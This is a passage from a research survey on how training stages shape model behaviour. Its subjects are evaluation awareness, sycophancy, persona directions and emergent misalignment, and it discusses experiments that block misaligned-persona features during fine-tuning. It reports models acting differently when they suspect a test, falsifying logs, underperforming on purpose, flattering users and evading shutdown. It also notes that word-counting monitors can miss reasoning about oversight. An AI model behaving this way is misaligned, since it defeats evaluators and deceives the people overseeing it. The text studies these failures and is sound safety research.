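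The researchers conclude that the models commit to an answer early and mention the test afterwards, so the remark reflects the answer instead of causing it. The contrast between the two positions supports this reading. But a sentence inserted late may have little effect even if the model hasn't decided, because it has already written a good deal of its own reasoning. Stopping the reasoning at the point of insertion and asking for an answer would help separate these explanations. If the model had already decided, that answer would usually match the one it gives after finishing its reasoning.

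We can learn little from either explanation about awareness that the model doesn't state. A model may recognise a test while it reads the prompt, and this recognition could produce both the remark and the refusal. Recognition would then be the intermediate and the remark only an indicator of it. Deleting the remark need not change the recognition, just as crossing out an answer on a depression questionnaire does not relieve depression. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. When they cut a mention of a test, the models often wrote another, and many cases reached the limit of 20 attempts. If the comparison excluded those cases, it missed the ones in which awareness was most persistent.

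*Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* gives a reason to think that the recognition comes early. Aranguri calculated how likely the model Kimi K2.5 was to write "The user might be testing" at each sentence break in its reasoning. Before the model had written anything, a randomly chosen test prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt 74% of the time. Among the test prompts, whether any of 100 answers to a prompt mentioned a test explained 24.9% of the variance in the score, while whether the particular answer mentioned one explained only 0.4%.

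The model is therefore almost equally likely to write the words in any two answers to the same prompt, and whether they appear is largely a matter of chance. The May study also compared such answers without altering the reasoning, and found differences of at most 3.7 percentage points. Because the underlying recognition is almost constant across these answers, the comparison could not have detected much of an effect of recognition.

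A model's behaviour can depend on recognising an evaluation even when its reasoning does not mention one. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) more often when a task looked like an evaluation. They then regenerated the reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. One model still used type hints 7.0 points more often in evaluation-like tasks, and another 65.3 points. The researchers trained this habit in deliberately, so the result shows that such a dependence is possible but does not show that ordinary models have it.

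Other evidence suggests that the words themselves sometimes matter. Aranguri reports that, in a parallel experiment with Bloom, sentences about being tested made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on Fortress, a benchmark of requests that threaten national security or public safety. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* describes steering and ablation in a model fine-tuned to behave differently in tests, and concludes that the model's statements that it was being tested reinforced the change in behaviour.

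The results do not directly contradict each other. The May study also included Kimi K2.5 among its eight models and found that awareness had almost no effect on how it answered harmful requests, so the choice of benchmark probably matters. Models rarely gave unsafe answers on the May study's benchmark, so awareness could not have made them much safer. Averaging across models also hid some effects. GPT-OSS-120b moved 26.1 points towards left-leaning political answers, while other models moved towards taking no side.

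The wording of the remark may matter too. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes remarks about a test of the model's ability to follow instructions from remarks about a test of its boundaries. In Qwen3-32B on Fortress, answers with the first kind of remark complied 24 to 46 points more often than answers with the second. The May study used the same few general sentences for all its benchmarks, and if remarks have opposite effects, their average can be close to zero. On the second of the four claims, then, a remark written midway through the reasoning seems to have little influence in most of the combinations tested. The influence of recognition itself remains an open question.

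### Awareness and misbehaviour in one training run

OpenAI tracked stated awareness of being tested across checkpoints of o3 during reinforcement training meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. When the model was tested for alignment, the share of its answers that mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training included no such tests. The model also reasoned more about how its answers might be scored or monitored, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

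In a scenario about a safety survey, the model could give a review board answers that differed from its private ones. It reasoned increasingly about oversight, but its misaligned actions fluctuated without a significant net change. If this reasoning had been enough to make the model behave well, misaligned actions should have fallen. The reasoning may still have had an effect that some other change cancelled.

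The next interval, from a late checkpoint of this training to the released model, gives a different picture.

| Scenario | Reasoning about scoring or oversight | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Here the two measures rise or fall together, which could mean that the reasoning made behaviour worse. It could also mean that safety training, which took place during this interval, changed both directly. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model stopped falsifying logs for good reasons or learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. In the latter case, that reasoning would still affect behaviour, but the measured intermediate would no longer capture it.

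The indicator's meaning also changed over the reinforcement run, as words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" came to refer more often to graders outside the scenario. A developer who counted these words would have mistaken part of this shift in vocabulary for a change in how often the model thought about oversight. A developer who counted only words like "test" would have missed the reasoning altogether.

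### Sycophancy before preference training

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Researchers have often blamed it on preference training, because people tend to favour answers that agree with them. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on three families of open models, whose developers had published checkpoints from each stage of training.

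The table gives scores in per cent on three benchmarks, and higher scores mean more sycophancy. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The Perez benchmark measures how often a model sides with the user's stated opinion, where 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT scores advice for flattery, evasiveness and acceptance of the user's assumptions.

| Benchmark | Model | Pretrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final |
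|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
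| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the fine-tuned checkpoint's score is at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy in these models was already present before preference training, so preference training did not create it.

The 92% figure sometimes understates the importance of preference training, because it attributes to fine-tuning sycophancy that pretraining had already produced. Tülu 3's score on the Perez benchmark rose by 19.9 points between pretraining and the end of preference training, and preference training accounted for 7.2 of those points, or 36%. In OLMo 3, the largest increase on that benchmark (11.7 points) came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

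The choice of waves can reverse the sign of an effect. On SycEval, fine-tuning seems to make SmolLM3 less sycophantic, because the fine-tuned model scores 12.5 points lower than the pretrained one. But SmolLM3 went through mid-training between those two stages, and it scored 24.5 afterwards. Compared with that checkpoint, fine-tuning made it 28.9 points more sycophantic. SmolLM3's developers made the final model by merging the preference-trained model with an earlier checkpoint specialised for long texts, so it isn't simply a later step in the sequence.

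The SycEval average also combines opposite changes. In all three families, fine-tuning made the models less likely to abandon correct answers in mathematics and more likely to abandon them in medicine. The score covers only questions that a model answered correctly at first, so the set of questions differs somewhat from checkpoint to checkpoint.

To find out what in the training might be responsible, Yang and colleagues looked for a sycophancy direction in each final model and measured how strongly the training data activated it. In two of the three families, the average fine-tuning example activated it at least as strongly as the average preference example. Fine-tuning used more examples than preference training in all three families, about 43 times as many in SmolLM3, 17 times as many in OLMo 3 and 7 times as many in Tülu 3.

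This is weaker evidence than the benchmark scores, because the direction also responds to other things. In two of the families, the highest-scoring data were math word problems about people. Steering the final OLMo 3 model along its direction raised sycophancy in open-ended answers by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of 3.4.

Preference training may also have acted indirectly. Other AI models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had been through preference training. Sycophancy could have reached the open models through that data, and no checkpoint of the open models would show that it came from there.

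### Directions that appear early and then rotate

Internal representations of traits can appear long before these later stages. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) searched 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 for directions corresponding to four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. At each checkpoint, they had the model continue stories about characters with the trait and characters with its opposite, then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets.

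They could extract usable directions within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and steering the fully trained model with these directions still made it express the traits more strongly. This fits Wang and colleagues' proposal that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened a persona the model already had. It also means that training has to change how active the persona is, or how strongly it affects the answers, since the mere existence of a persona direction cannot be the intermediate.

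The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining, where 1 means two directions coincide and 0 means they are at right angles. That is much more than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. The stories used to find the directions also changed, with sadism becoming more common in the "evil" stories early in pretraining, so an early direction may represent a somewhat different trait from a later one with the same name.

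Measuring an early checkpoint with a direction from the final model can therefore show growth that never happened. Suppose a trait's strength stays at 1 throughout training, but its direction rotates, starting at a similarity of 0.3 to the final direction. A probe built on the final direction would give a reading of 0.3 at the start and 1 at the end. The developer would report that the intermediate had more than tripled, and the estimate of path a would come entirely from the rotation.

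The representation of evaluation awareness also rotates during training. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator. In OLMo 3 models of two sizes, this direction separated benchmark questions from ordinary conversations after pretraining, and separated them better after supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned direction had a similarity to the pretrained one of 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. The directions at the fine-tuned, preference-trained and final checkpoints were almost identical, with similarities of at least 0.998.

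Statements about being tested followed a different pattern. In the larger model, the share of answers with at least a weak sign of awareness rose from 0.9% after pretraining to 3.4% after fine-tuning, 3.8% after preference training and 6.1% at the end of training. The direction hardly moved during the last increase, so something else must have changed, such as how active the representation was or how readily the model put it into words. In all six models in the study, how test-like a prompt scored on the direction was only weakly correlated with whether the model made such statements (below 0.19 in absolute value).

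The order in which a representation and the statements become measurable depends partly on the sensitivity of the measurements, so detecting the representation first may not support mediation. Suppose recognition and stated awareness grow together at a steady rate, from zero to full strength over 1,000 updates. If a probe detects recognition at 10% of its strength and a judge notices statements at 50%, recognition will seem to lead by 400 updates. Moskvoretskii and colleagues face a similar problem because their method needs a checkpoint that can write coherent stories. Their 0.22% is therefore the latest point at which the directions could have formed.

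In two of these studies, the apparent effect of preference training on sycophancy depends on how it is measured. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that steering OLMo 3 towards sycophancy had a smaller effect after preference training, and they describe this as suppression of the persona. Yang and colleagues found that the same stage made OLMo 3 slightly more sycophantic on all three of their benchmarks. The findings are compatible, because a model that already flatters users has less room to become more flattering when steered. However, only the benchmarks measure how sycophantic the model is without steering.

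### What a series of checkpoints cannot order

In a study of people, depression in March can affect how a parent behaves in June, whereas a language model's caution affects an answer while the model computes it. Each training update also changes caution and behaviour together. The delay between two checkpoints therefore shows when the model acquired each property, not how long caution takes to act.

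A model's earlier properties can still influence its later training. Fine-tuning may strengthen an existing representation more easily than it builds a new one. In reinforcement training the link is more direct, because the model learns from its own answers. If a cautious model asks more questions and the grader rewards those questions, caution at one checkpoint helps determine behaviour at the next. An autoregressive statistical model with lagged paths therefore makes more sense for reinforcement training than for fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples.

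Training stages are also poor substitutes for experimental treatments, because they differ in data and number of examples as well as method. The rise in sycophancy during supervised fine-tuning could come from learning by imitation, from the particular answers the model imitated, or from the number of them. Separating these explanations would require new training runs, such as one that uses the same method on data with the flattering answers removed.

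The sample is also small. Nine comparisons of sycophancy come from only three families, and three of the four increases after preference training are in OLMo 3. Even an increase in all three families would occur by chance one time in eight if increases and decreases were equally likely. The families also share training data. SmolLM3 took its preference data from the Tülu 3 mixture, and the fine-tuning data for OLMo 3 include word problems made for Tülu 3.

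### How the choice of checkpoints changes the path

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested 16 training checkpoints of a reasoning version of OLMo 3 on the same 76 scenarios. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed what the researchers call instrumental behaviour, which could help an AI system achieve almost any goal. Examples include evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding what it is doing.

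The rate was 25.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 38.2% after preference training. During reinforcement training it reached 46.1% at step 200 and then fell to 11.8% in the final model. A developer who compared the fine-tuned model with step 200 would conclude that the later training had made behaviour much worse. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the final model gives an improvement of 13.2 points. To measure the effect of reinforcement training alone, the right starting point is the preference-trained model, which gives an improvement of 26.3 points.

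The same choice can reverse the estimated effect of an intermediate on behaviour. For example, if an internal property rose by one unit from each of these four checkpoints to the next, the choice could change the sign of the slope of the instrumental rate on that property.

| Checkpoints in the analysis | Change in instrumental rate per unit of the property |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, preference-trained, step 200 | +10.5 points |
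| Fine-tuned, final | −4.4 points |
| All four | −3.2 points |

With the first set, the property seems to cause instrumental behaviour, and with either of the others it seems to prevent it. The property could just as well have no influence, because anything that rises steadily during training would give the same slopes.

The peak at step 200 deserves little weight. Its 95% interval, based on 76 scenarios, runs from 34% to 58%, and the neighbouring checkpoints scored 34.2% and 38.2%. The nine checkpoints from step 50 to step 450 average 38.0%, almost exactly the rate before reinforcement training began. The data therefore fit a simpler history, in which the rate rose during preference training, stayed level for the first few hundred steps of reinforcement training and then fell.

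The fall is better supported than the rise. Between the fine-tuned and final models, 13 scenarios stopped producing instrumental behaviour and three started (p = 0.02 in a two-sided sign test). Between the fine-tuned and preference-trained models, 18 started and eight stopped (p = 0.08).

However, the whole trajectory may depend on one judge, GPT-4o. When Alparslan and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the same responses, it agreed with GPT-4o on 55% of them at step 200 and 88% at the end. The researchers interpret the high final agreement as a sign that the last responses are easier to classify. But at the fine-tuned checkpoint, at step 800 and in the final model, agreement is exactly 100% minus GPT-4o's instrumental rate, as it would be if Gemini had found nothing instrumental at any of these points. In that case, agreement would rise automatically as GPT-4o's rate fell, and would not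 confirm the fall.

The researchers also cut off responses at 1,024 tokens, which may be a problem because reasoning models often write more as reinforcement training proceeds. If later checkpoints more often reached the limit before describing what they would do, that would account for part of the fall. An analyst would need to check how many responses were cut off at each checkpoint.

### When dense checkpoints help

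Closely spaced checkpoints are most useful for ruling out explanations. If a behaviour is already strong before the supposed intermediate changes, that change cannot have produced it, provided the measurement could have detected an earlier change in the intermediate. If the intermediate changes first, that is much weaker evidence that it produced the behaviour, because a common cause could produce the same order.

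To show which of two changes came first, the waves must be closer together than the changes are. In the OLMo 3 study, the instrumental rate fell from 31.6% to 22.4% between steps 600 and 800. If an internal property changed at step 650 and behaviour at step 700, both changes would first appear at step 800. Saving a checkpoint every ten steps between 600 and 800 could show which came first, but checkpoints that frequent would add little during the period when the rate was level.

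Checkpoints that are closer together also require more precise measurement, because less changes from one to the next. If the rate is near 40% and each checkpoint is tested on a separate sample of items, a standard error of 3 percentage points for the difference between two checkpoints requires about 530 items per checkpoint. A standard error of 0.3 points requires a hundred times as many. Testing every checkpoint on the same items reduces these numbers, but 76 items are still far too few to tell which of two small changes came first.

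Dense checkpoints help more when there are several training runs. If a property changes before the behaviour in every run, and the behaviour changes later in runs where the property changes later, the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. A common cause of both changes could still produce this pattern if it occurs at different times in different runs.

An abrupt change in behaviour gives the best opportunity for an experiment. The checkpoints just before and after it differ in fewer ways than checkpoints from the start and end of a training stage, and only a limited amount of training data lies between them. A developer could read that data and patch the suspected intermediate from the earlier checkpoint into the later one to see whether the old behaviour returns.

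## The misaligned persona: blocking an intermediate during training

Checkpoints can show that a property changed before a behaviour did. A researcher who controls the training can also repeat the training while preventing the property from changing. If the behaviour then does not appear, the property probably mediated the effect of training. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with the persona from the opening example of bad car advice.

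That example is a case of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with undisclosed security flaws. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), they found that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. What the model learned therefore seems to depend on what the examples imply about the kind of assistant that would write them.

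### Finding the persona and steering it both ways

Wang and colleagues ranked the features of their autoencoder by how much each one's activation rose after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on bad advice, then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment at steering strengths that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The toxic persona feature ranked tenth by increase in activation but had the strongest effect on behaviour. Several of the others were active on sarcasm or satire.

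Steering towards the toxic persona made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. OpenAI's companion article, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), reports that steering away almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information.

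The increase in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the feature rose noticeably at 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A developer could therefore use the feature as an early warning, but misalignment that appears only above a threshold does not fit the linear formula a × b.

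The study supports the first two of the four claims well. Its support for the third is weaker because steering did not return the feature to its level before training, just as in the Sonnet 4.5 experiments.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, a replication in four open models, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice about the same subject, to remove changes due to the subject alone. They chose about 30 candidate features per model, and a fifth of these produced misalignment when steered. Features drawn at random from those that had shifted most almost never did. The two paths can be only loosely connected, since the features that training changed most did not have the strongest effects. The features that best induced misalignment also did not always suppress it.

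Intervening on one feature in Gemma 3 27B raised misalignment to 62%, while fine-tuning had produced at most 35%. Because the intervention had a larger effect than the training, we cannot use it to work out how much of the training's effect went through that feature.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated the harmful features, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. Emergent misalignment therefore cannot be fully explained by bad examples strengthening a villain learned from the web, because the form of the examples matters as well as their subject.

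### Features that protect against misalignment

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some features. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features that had weakened most. Many of those most effective at suppressing misalignment related to answering questions and giving advice. The feature that had weakened most was most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and OpenAI named it the "assistant persona". Turning it back up reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in every misaligned model.

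Turning such features down in the original model often had little effect. OpenAI therefore distinguishes features that drive misalignment, such as the toxic persona, from features that protect against it.

With two such intermediates, the indirect effects can add up to more than the total effect. Suppose a trained model gives harmful answers 40% of the time, but never does so if either the toxic persona or the assistant persona returns to its original level. With training kept in place, the indirect effect through each persona is 40 points, and the total effect is also 40. Under Pearl's definition, both indirect effects are zero, as in the aspirin example. GPT-4o does not follow this pattern exactly, because steering towards the toxic persona alone was enough to make it misaligned. Still, finding that one feature can remove nearly all the misalignment does not rule out effects through other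 features.

### Has training damaged the personas instead?

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to represent different characters and keep them apart. They asked models from four families to answer a moral questionnaire while playing each of 100 characters, and repeated every question ten times. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code.

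The answers also became less repeatable. A measure of their stability fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code, so most of this loss comes from fine-tuning in general. General knowledge was not detectably worse, which is evidence against a broad loss of ability. In one model, Qwen3-235B, the internal representations of 1,000 characters varied along fewer directions in the final layers after training on insecure code. Moving every character equally far towards a villain would not produce that change. However, this comparison used only one training run per dataset.

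Costa and Vicente say the two accounts are compatible, because a model could shift towards a villain and also become worse at playing any character. They also say the toxic persona feature might reflect either change. If damage to the personas activates this feature and also produces harmful answers by another route, the damage is a common cause that training affects, and the feature's growth would exaggerate the feature's role. To separate the accounts, they suggest fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to keep its original answers when playing characters. If the model still became misaligned, the damage would not be necessary for misalignment.

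There may also be less for a persona to explain. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. This distance predicted how harmful the answers would be after fine-tuning. A simple switch to an evil character would not obviously make the model's behaviour depend on distance from the training data. Costa and Vicente note that instructing a model to play an evil character produces a different relation between distance and behaviour. A persona could still carry part of the effect if it becomes more active on prompts that resemble the training data.

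### Holding 20 features in place

A more direct test is to repeat the harmful training while holding the suspected features near their original levels. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers. They first trained a misaligned version on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, then selected features of layer 20 in three stages:

1. They ran the original and misaligned models on Wang and colleagues' 44 prompts, and kept the 250 features that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.
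2. They steered the original model in the direction of each feature's change and the misaligned model in the opposite direction. They kept about 80 features that created the most misalignment in the original and removed the most from the other.
3. For each of these, they found the strongest steering that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Among features that could both create and remove misalignment at that strength, they chose the 20 that removed the most.

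They then went back to the original model and trained it on the bad advice again, with a penalty added to the usual training loss:

total loss = usual loss + λ × penalty

penalty = average of [ Σ over K⁺ of max(0, z − z₀)² + Σ over K⁻ of max(0, z₀ − z)² ]

Here z is a feature's activation in the model being trained, and z₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model reading the same text. K⁺ contains the chosen features whose activations had risen in the misaligned model, and K⁻ contains those whose activations had fallen. The average is taken over the tokens of the training answers. Suppose a K⁺ feature has an original activation of 1.0. If training raises the activation to 1.5, the feature adds 0.25 to the penalty, but if training lowers it to 0.8, the feature adds nothing. λ sets how much the penalty matters compared with learning the bad advice.

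The penalty comes closer to Y(1, M(0)) than steering does because it compares each feature with its activation in the original model, whereas steering subtracts an arbitrary amount. The penalty also leaves everything else free to change.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured misalignment on 29 prompts that they had not used to select features. Without the penalty, the misalignment rate was 40%, compared with 0% in the original model. With λ at 1,000, it fell to 21%, with almost no increase in incoherent answers. With λ at 100,000, it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent.

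An answer that the judges call incoherent cannot count as misaligned, so incoherence can hide misalignment. If all the incoherent answers would otherwise have been misaligned, the misalignment rate at the stronger setting would be 14.8% instead of 2.8%, and the reduction would be 63% instead of 93%. Another run suggests that this extreme assumption is too pessimistic. When the researchers froze all the layers after layer 20, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% while incoherence stayed near its original level.

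The 20 features from financial advice also reduced misalignment in other subjects. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used them to constrain training in six domains, including health, law and vulnerable code. At λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average and incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points. The models still learned to give the bad advice in the training data, and their score on that measure fell by only 4% in relative terms. This matters for the third claim because a penalty that stopped the model learning would also prevent misalignment.

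In Nadaf's experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, removing a set of persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. But removing the persona directions also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. The misalignment may have disappeared because the model never learned that behaviour, in which case the result does not show how much of the effect of learning it passes through the persona.

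### How specific is the block?

Several controls test whether the choice of features matters. Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment. This is a weak control, because most features hardly change during such training, and penalising a feature that would not have changed has no effect. Vetter and colleagues found that only 7% to 27% of features shifted at all in their models.

Two harder comparisons are more informative. Penalising the 20 features that had shifted most, without testing them by steering, reduced misalignment only partly. Penalising the chosen 20, but shuffling which were stopped from rising and which from falling, was also much less effective. The penalty's effect therefore depends on the direction in which it constrains each feature, not just on constraining active features. Penalising only the rising features or only the falling ones was less effective than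 penalising both, which fits OpenAI's finding that some features protect against misalignment.

The effect depends on the features in combination more than on each one individually. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu increased the number of penalised features from 10 to 13, misalignment dropped sharply, but penalising only the three additional features had little effect. An analyst who added features one at a time would have credited these three with a reduction that needed all 13.

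The share of misalignment attributable to the set is uncertain because the estimate rises from just under half at λ = 1,000 to 93% at λ = 100,000. If the stronger penalty only held the features more firmly, the larger estimate would be better. But training drove the penalty near zero across the whole range of strengths. Either the small movements that remained at weaker settings had large effects, or a strong penalty also changes training in some other way. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

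### Why misalignment came back

All of these results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties, reaching about 32% in one model after two passes with λ at 3,000. They considered three explanations.

One possibility was that the features had changed meaning, so the penalty no longer constrained what it was meant to. The autoencoder still reconstructed layer 20's activations accurately, which the researchers treat as evidence against this, though only limited evidence, as it was for Sonnet 4.5.

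Misalignment also returned when the researchers froze the layers after layer 20, which the penalty does not reach, so its return did not require those layers to learn to produce misalignment by themselves. The researchers then took the model in which misalignment had returned and, as it wrote each token, replaced its layer-20 activation with the original model's. Misalignment fell to zero and the answers stayed coherent, although the later layers were unchanged. Whatever produced the misalignment was therefore already present at layer 20.

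The remaining explanation, which they favour, is that training produced misalignment through other features at or before layer 20. When they repeated the search on the new model, they found 20 features that could still create and remove misalignment, but with only about 60% of the original set's effect. Adding new features to the penalty, for a total of 100, kept misalignment lower during longer training.

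Rerouting is the most plausible explanation, but the tests do not fully distinguish it from a change in what the features mean. Replacing the whole layer-20 activation removes both new features and old ones whose roles have changed. The larger set may also have worked better partly because of its size, since penalising more features generally reduced misalignment in the first pass too.

The 20 original features could also have become active again on the test prompts but not on the training answers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that the features had not become active again, because the penalty stayed near zero while misalignment returned. But the penalty covers only the training answers, which are about finance, and the misalignment appeared on other prompts. Measuring the features on the 29 test prompts would show whether this happened.

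### When blocking one path changes another

A structural model treats each equation as a separate mechanism. If a researcher sets M to a chosen value, the equation for M no longer applies, but every other equation stays the same. This assumption, often called modularity, lets an analyst delete one path from a diagram and calculate what the remaining paths would do. It is reasonable when a researcher alters an activation in an AI model after training, because the weights cannot change in response.

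During training they can. An optimiser reduces whatever error remains, so blocking one way of reducing it leaves more pressure on the others.

A small invented model shows how much this can matter. Suppose two internal properties, M and N, each help a model to imitate bad advice, and each also makes it harmful elsewhere. Training continues until M + N = 1, and harm is proportional to M + N. M is easier to change, so it grows four times as fast:

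rate of change of M = 2 × (1 − M − N)

rate of change of N = 0.5 × (1 − M − N)

Time is measured in passes through the data. Without a block, M produces 80% of the harm at every point. If a researcher holds M at zero, N grows in its place.

| | After 1 pass | After 4 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without a block | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Part of it due to N | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Harm with M blocked | 0.39 | 0.86 |
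| Share that M seems to carry | 57% | 14% |
| Share that M carried in the unblocked run | 80% | 80% |

A structural model with fixed paths predicts that harm with M blocked will equal the part of the harm due to N, which is 0.18 after one pass and 0.20 after four. The actual figures are higher because blocking M strengthened N. M appears less important as training continues, even though its role in the unblocked run never changed.

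Patching M in the finished, unblocked model therefore measures how much of its harm depends on M, whereas blocking M during training measures how harmful the model would have become if it had never been able to use M. A developer looking for a way to prevent misalignment needs the result from blocking, while patching is the relevant test for a claim about how a particular training run worked.

BLOCK-EM's 93%, measured after one pass, is an answer to the second question. The figure understates how much the 20 features carried in the unblocked run if other features had already begun to compensate by then, and overstates it if the penalty also suppressed changes outside those 20.

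### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

Whether training uses a persona at all can depend on how the developer updates the weights. Full fine-tuning changes all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses fewer computing resources, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. These can change each weight matrix only in a limited number of directions, and that number is called the rank.

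Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared low-rank training with full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-32B. They trained four models with each method on the same insecure code, taken from the original discovery. The low-rank models gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, and the fully fine-tuned models 0.3%. With low-rank training, misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64.

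They measured the persona as a direction, calculated by subtracting the average activations for aligned answers from the average for misaligned answers. Low-rank training on insecure code moved the model's activations towards this direction (cosine similarity 0.11), and full fine-tuning moved them away from it (−0.10). On a separate set of answers, both methods moved the instruction-tuned model away from the direction, but full fine-tuning moved it further. The evidence that the two methods differ is therefore stronger than the evidence that low-rank training moves the model towards the persona.

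Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the persona is a shortcut. A low-rank update has little capacity to build a new mechanism for writing insecure code, so training strengthens an existing persona that can already produce it to some extent. Full fine-tuning has the capacity to build a dedicated mechanism and does not need the persona. As evidence, they found that steering the original model towards the persona made insecure code easier to predict, but the same steering made almost no difference after full fine-tuning.

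The pattern does not hold for all data. Training on bad medical advice made models misaligned about 22% of the time under full fine-tuning and 25% under low-rank training. Drake and Eberstadt propose that the medical examples are close to broad misalignment in the model's representations, so even unconstrained full fine-tuning ends up there. However, their direct measure of this closeness only weakly separates medical advice from code.

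### Removing a direction after training and opposing it during training

The fully fine-tuned medical model misbehaved often enough to test ablation. Removing its own persona direction from a band of layers reduced misalignment from 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction left it at about 22%. At face value, the persona direction accounts for a little over half of the misalignment.

The choice of persona direction matters a great deal, however. Removing the direction derived from the insecure-code models did not reduce misalignment in the medical model. Drake and Eberstadt also built a persona direction separately, using instructions to the original model. Removing it did not reduce the medical model's misalignment either, although adding it to other models did make them misaligned. After a correction for the general shape of the activation space, the code and medical directions had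 a similarity of only 0.27, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for code directions from different training runs.

These results seem to conflict with BLOCK-EM, in which features from financial advice worked across six domains. This may be because the studies used different models, and because a set of 20 features can cover several partly overlapping personas, while a single direction covers one.

Drake and Eberstadt next repeated the medical training while steering the model away from its persona direction. Misalignment rose in all three training runs, from about 19% to 28% on average. If the direction simply carried part of the effect, opposing it should have reduced misalignment. Steering along random directions lowered misalignment to 12%. In the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, steering away from the persona direction raised misalignment from 24% to 50%.

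They interpret this as compensation. Suppose that fitting the medical data requires the persona at level m, and that the researcher subtracts s from it throughout training. The weights must then supply m + s. Once the steering stops, the persona is at m + s, which is stronger than ordinary training would have made it. Training seems to have bypassed the blocked features in BLOCK-EM, whereas here it probably counteracted the steering along the steered direction itself.

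For the insecure code, removing the persona direction during low-rank training did help.

| Training | Intervention on the persona direction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank, insecure code | Removed during training | 4.8% → 1.6% |
| Full, insecure code | Steered towards during training | 0.5% → 0.5% |
| Full, medical advice | Removed after training | 21% → 10% |
| Full, medical advice | Steered away during training | 19% → 28% |

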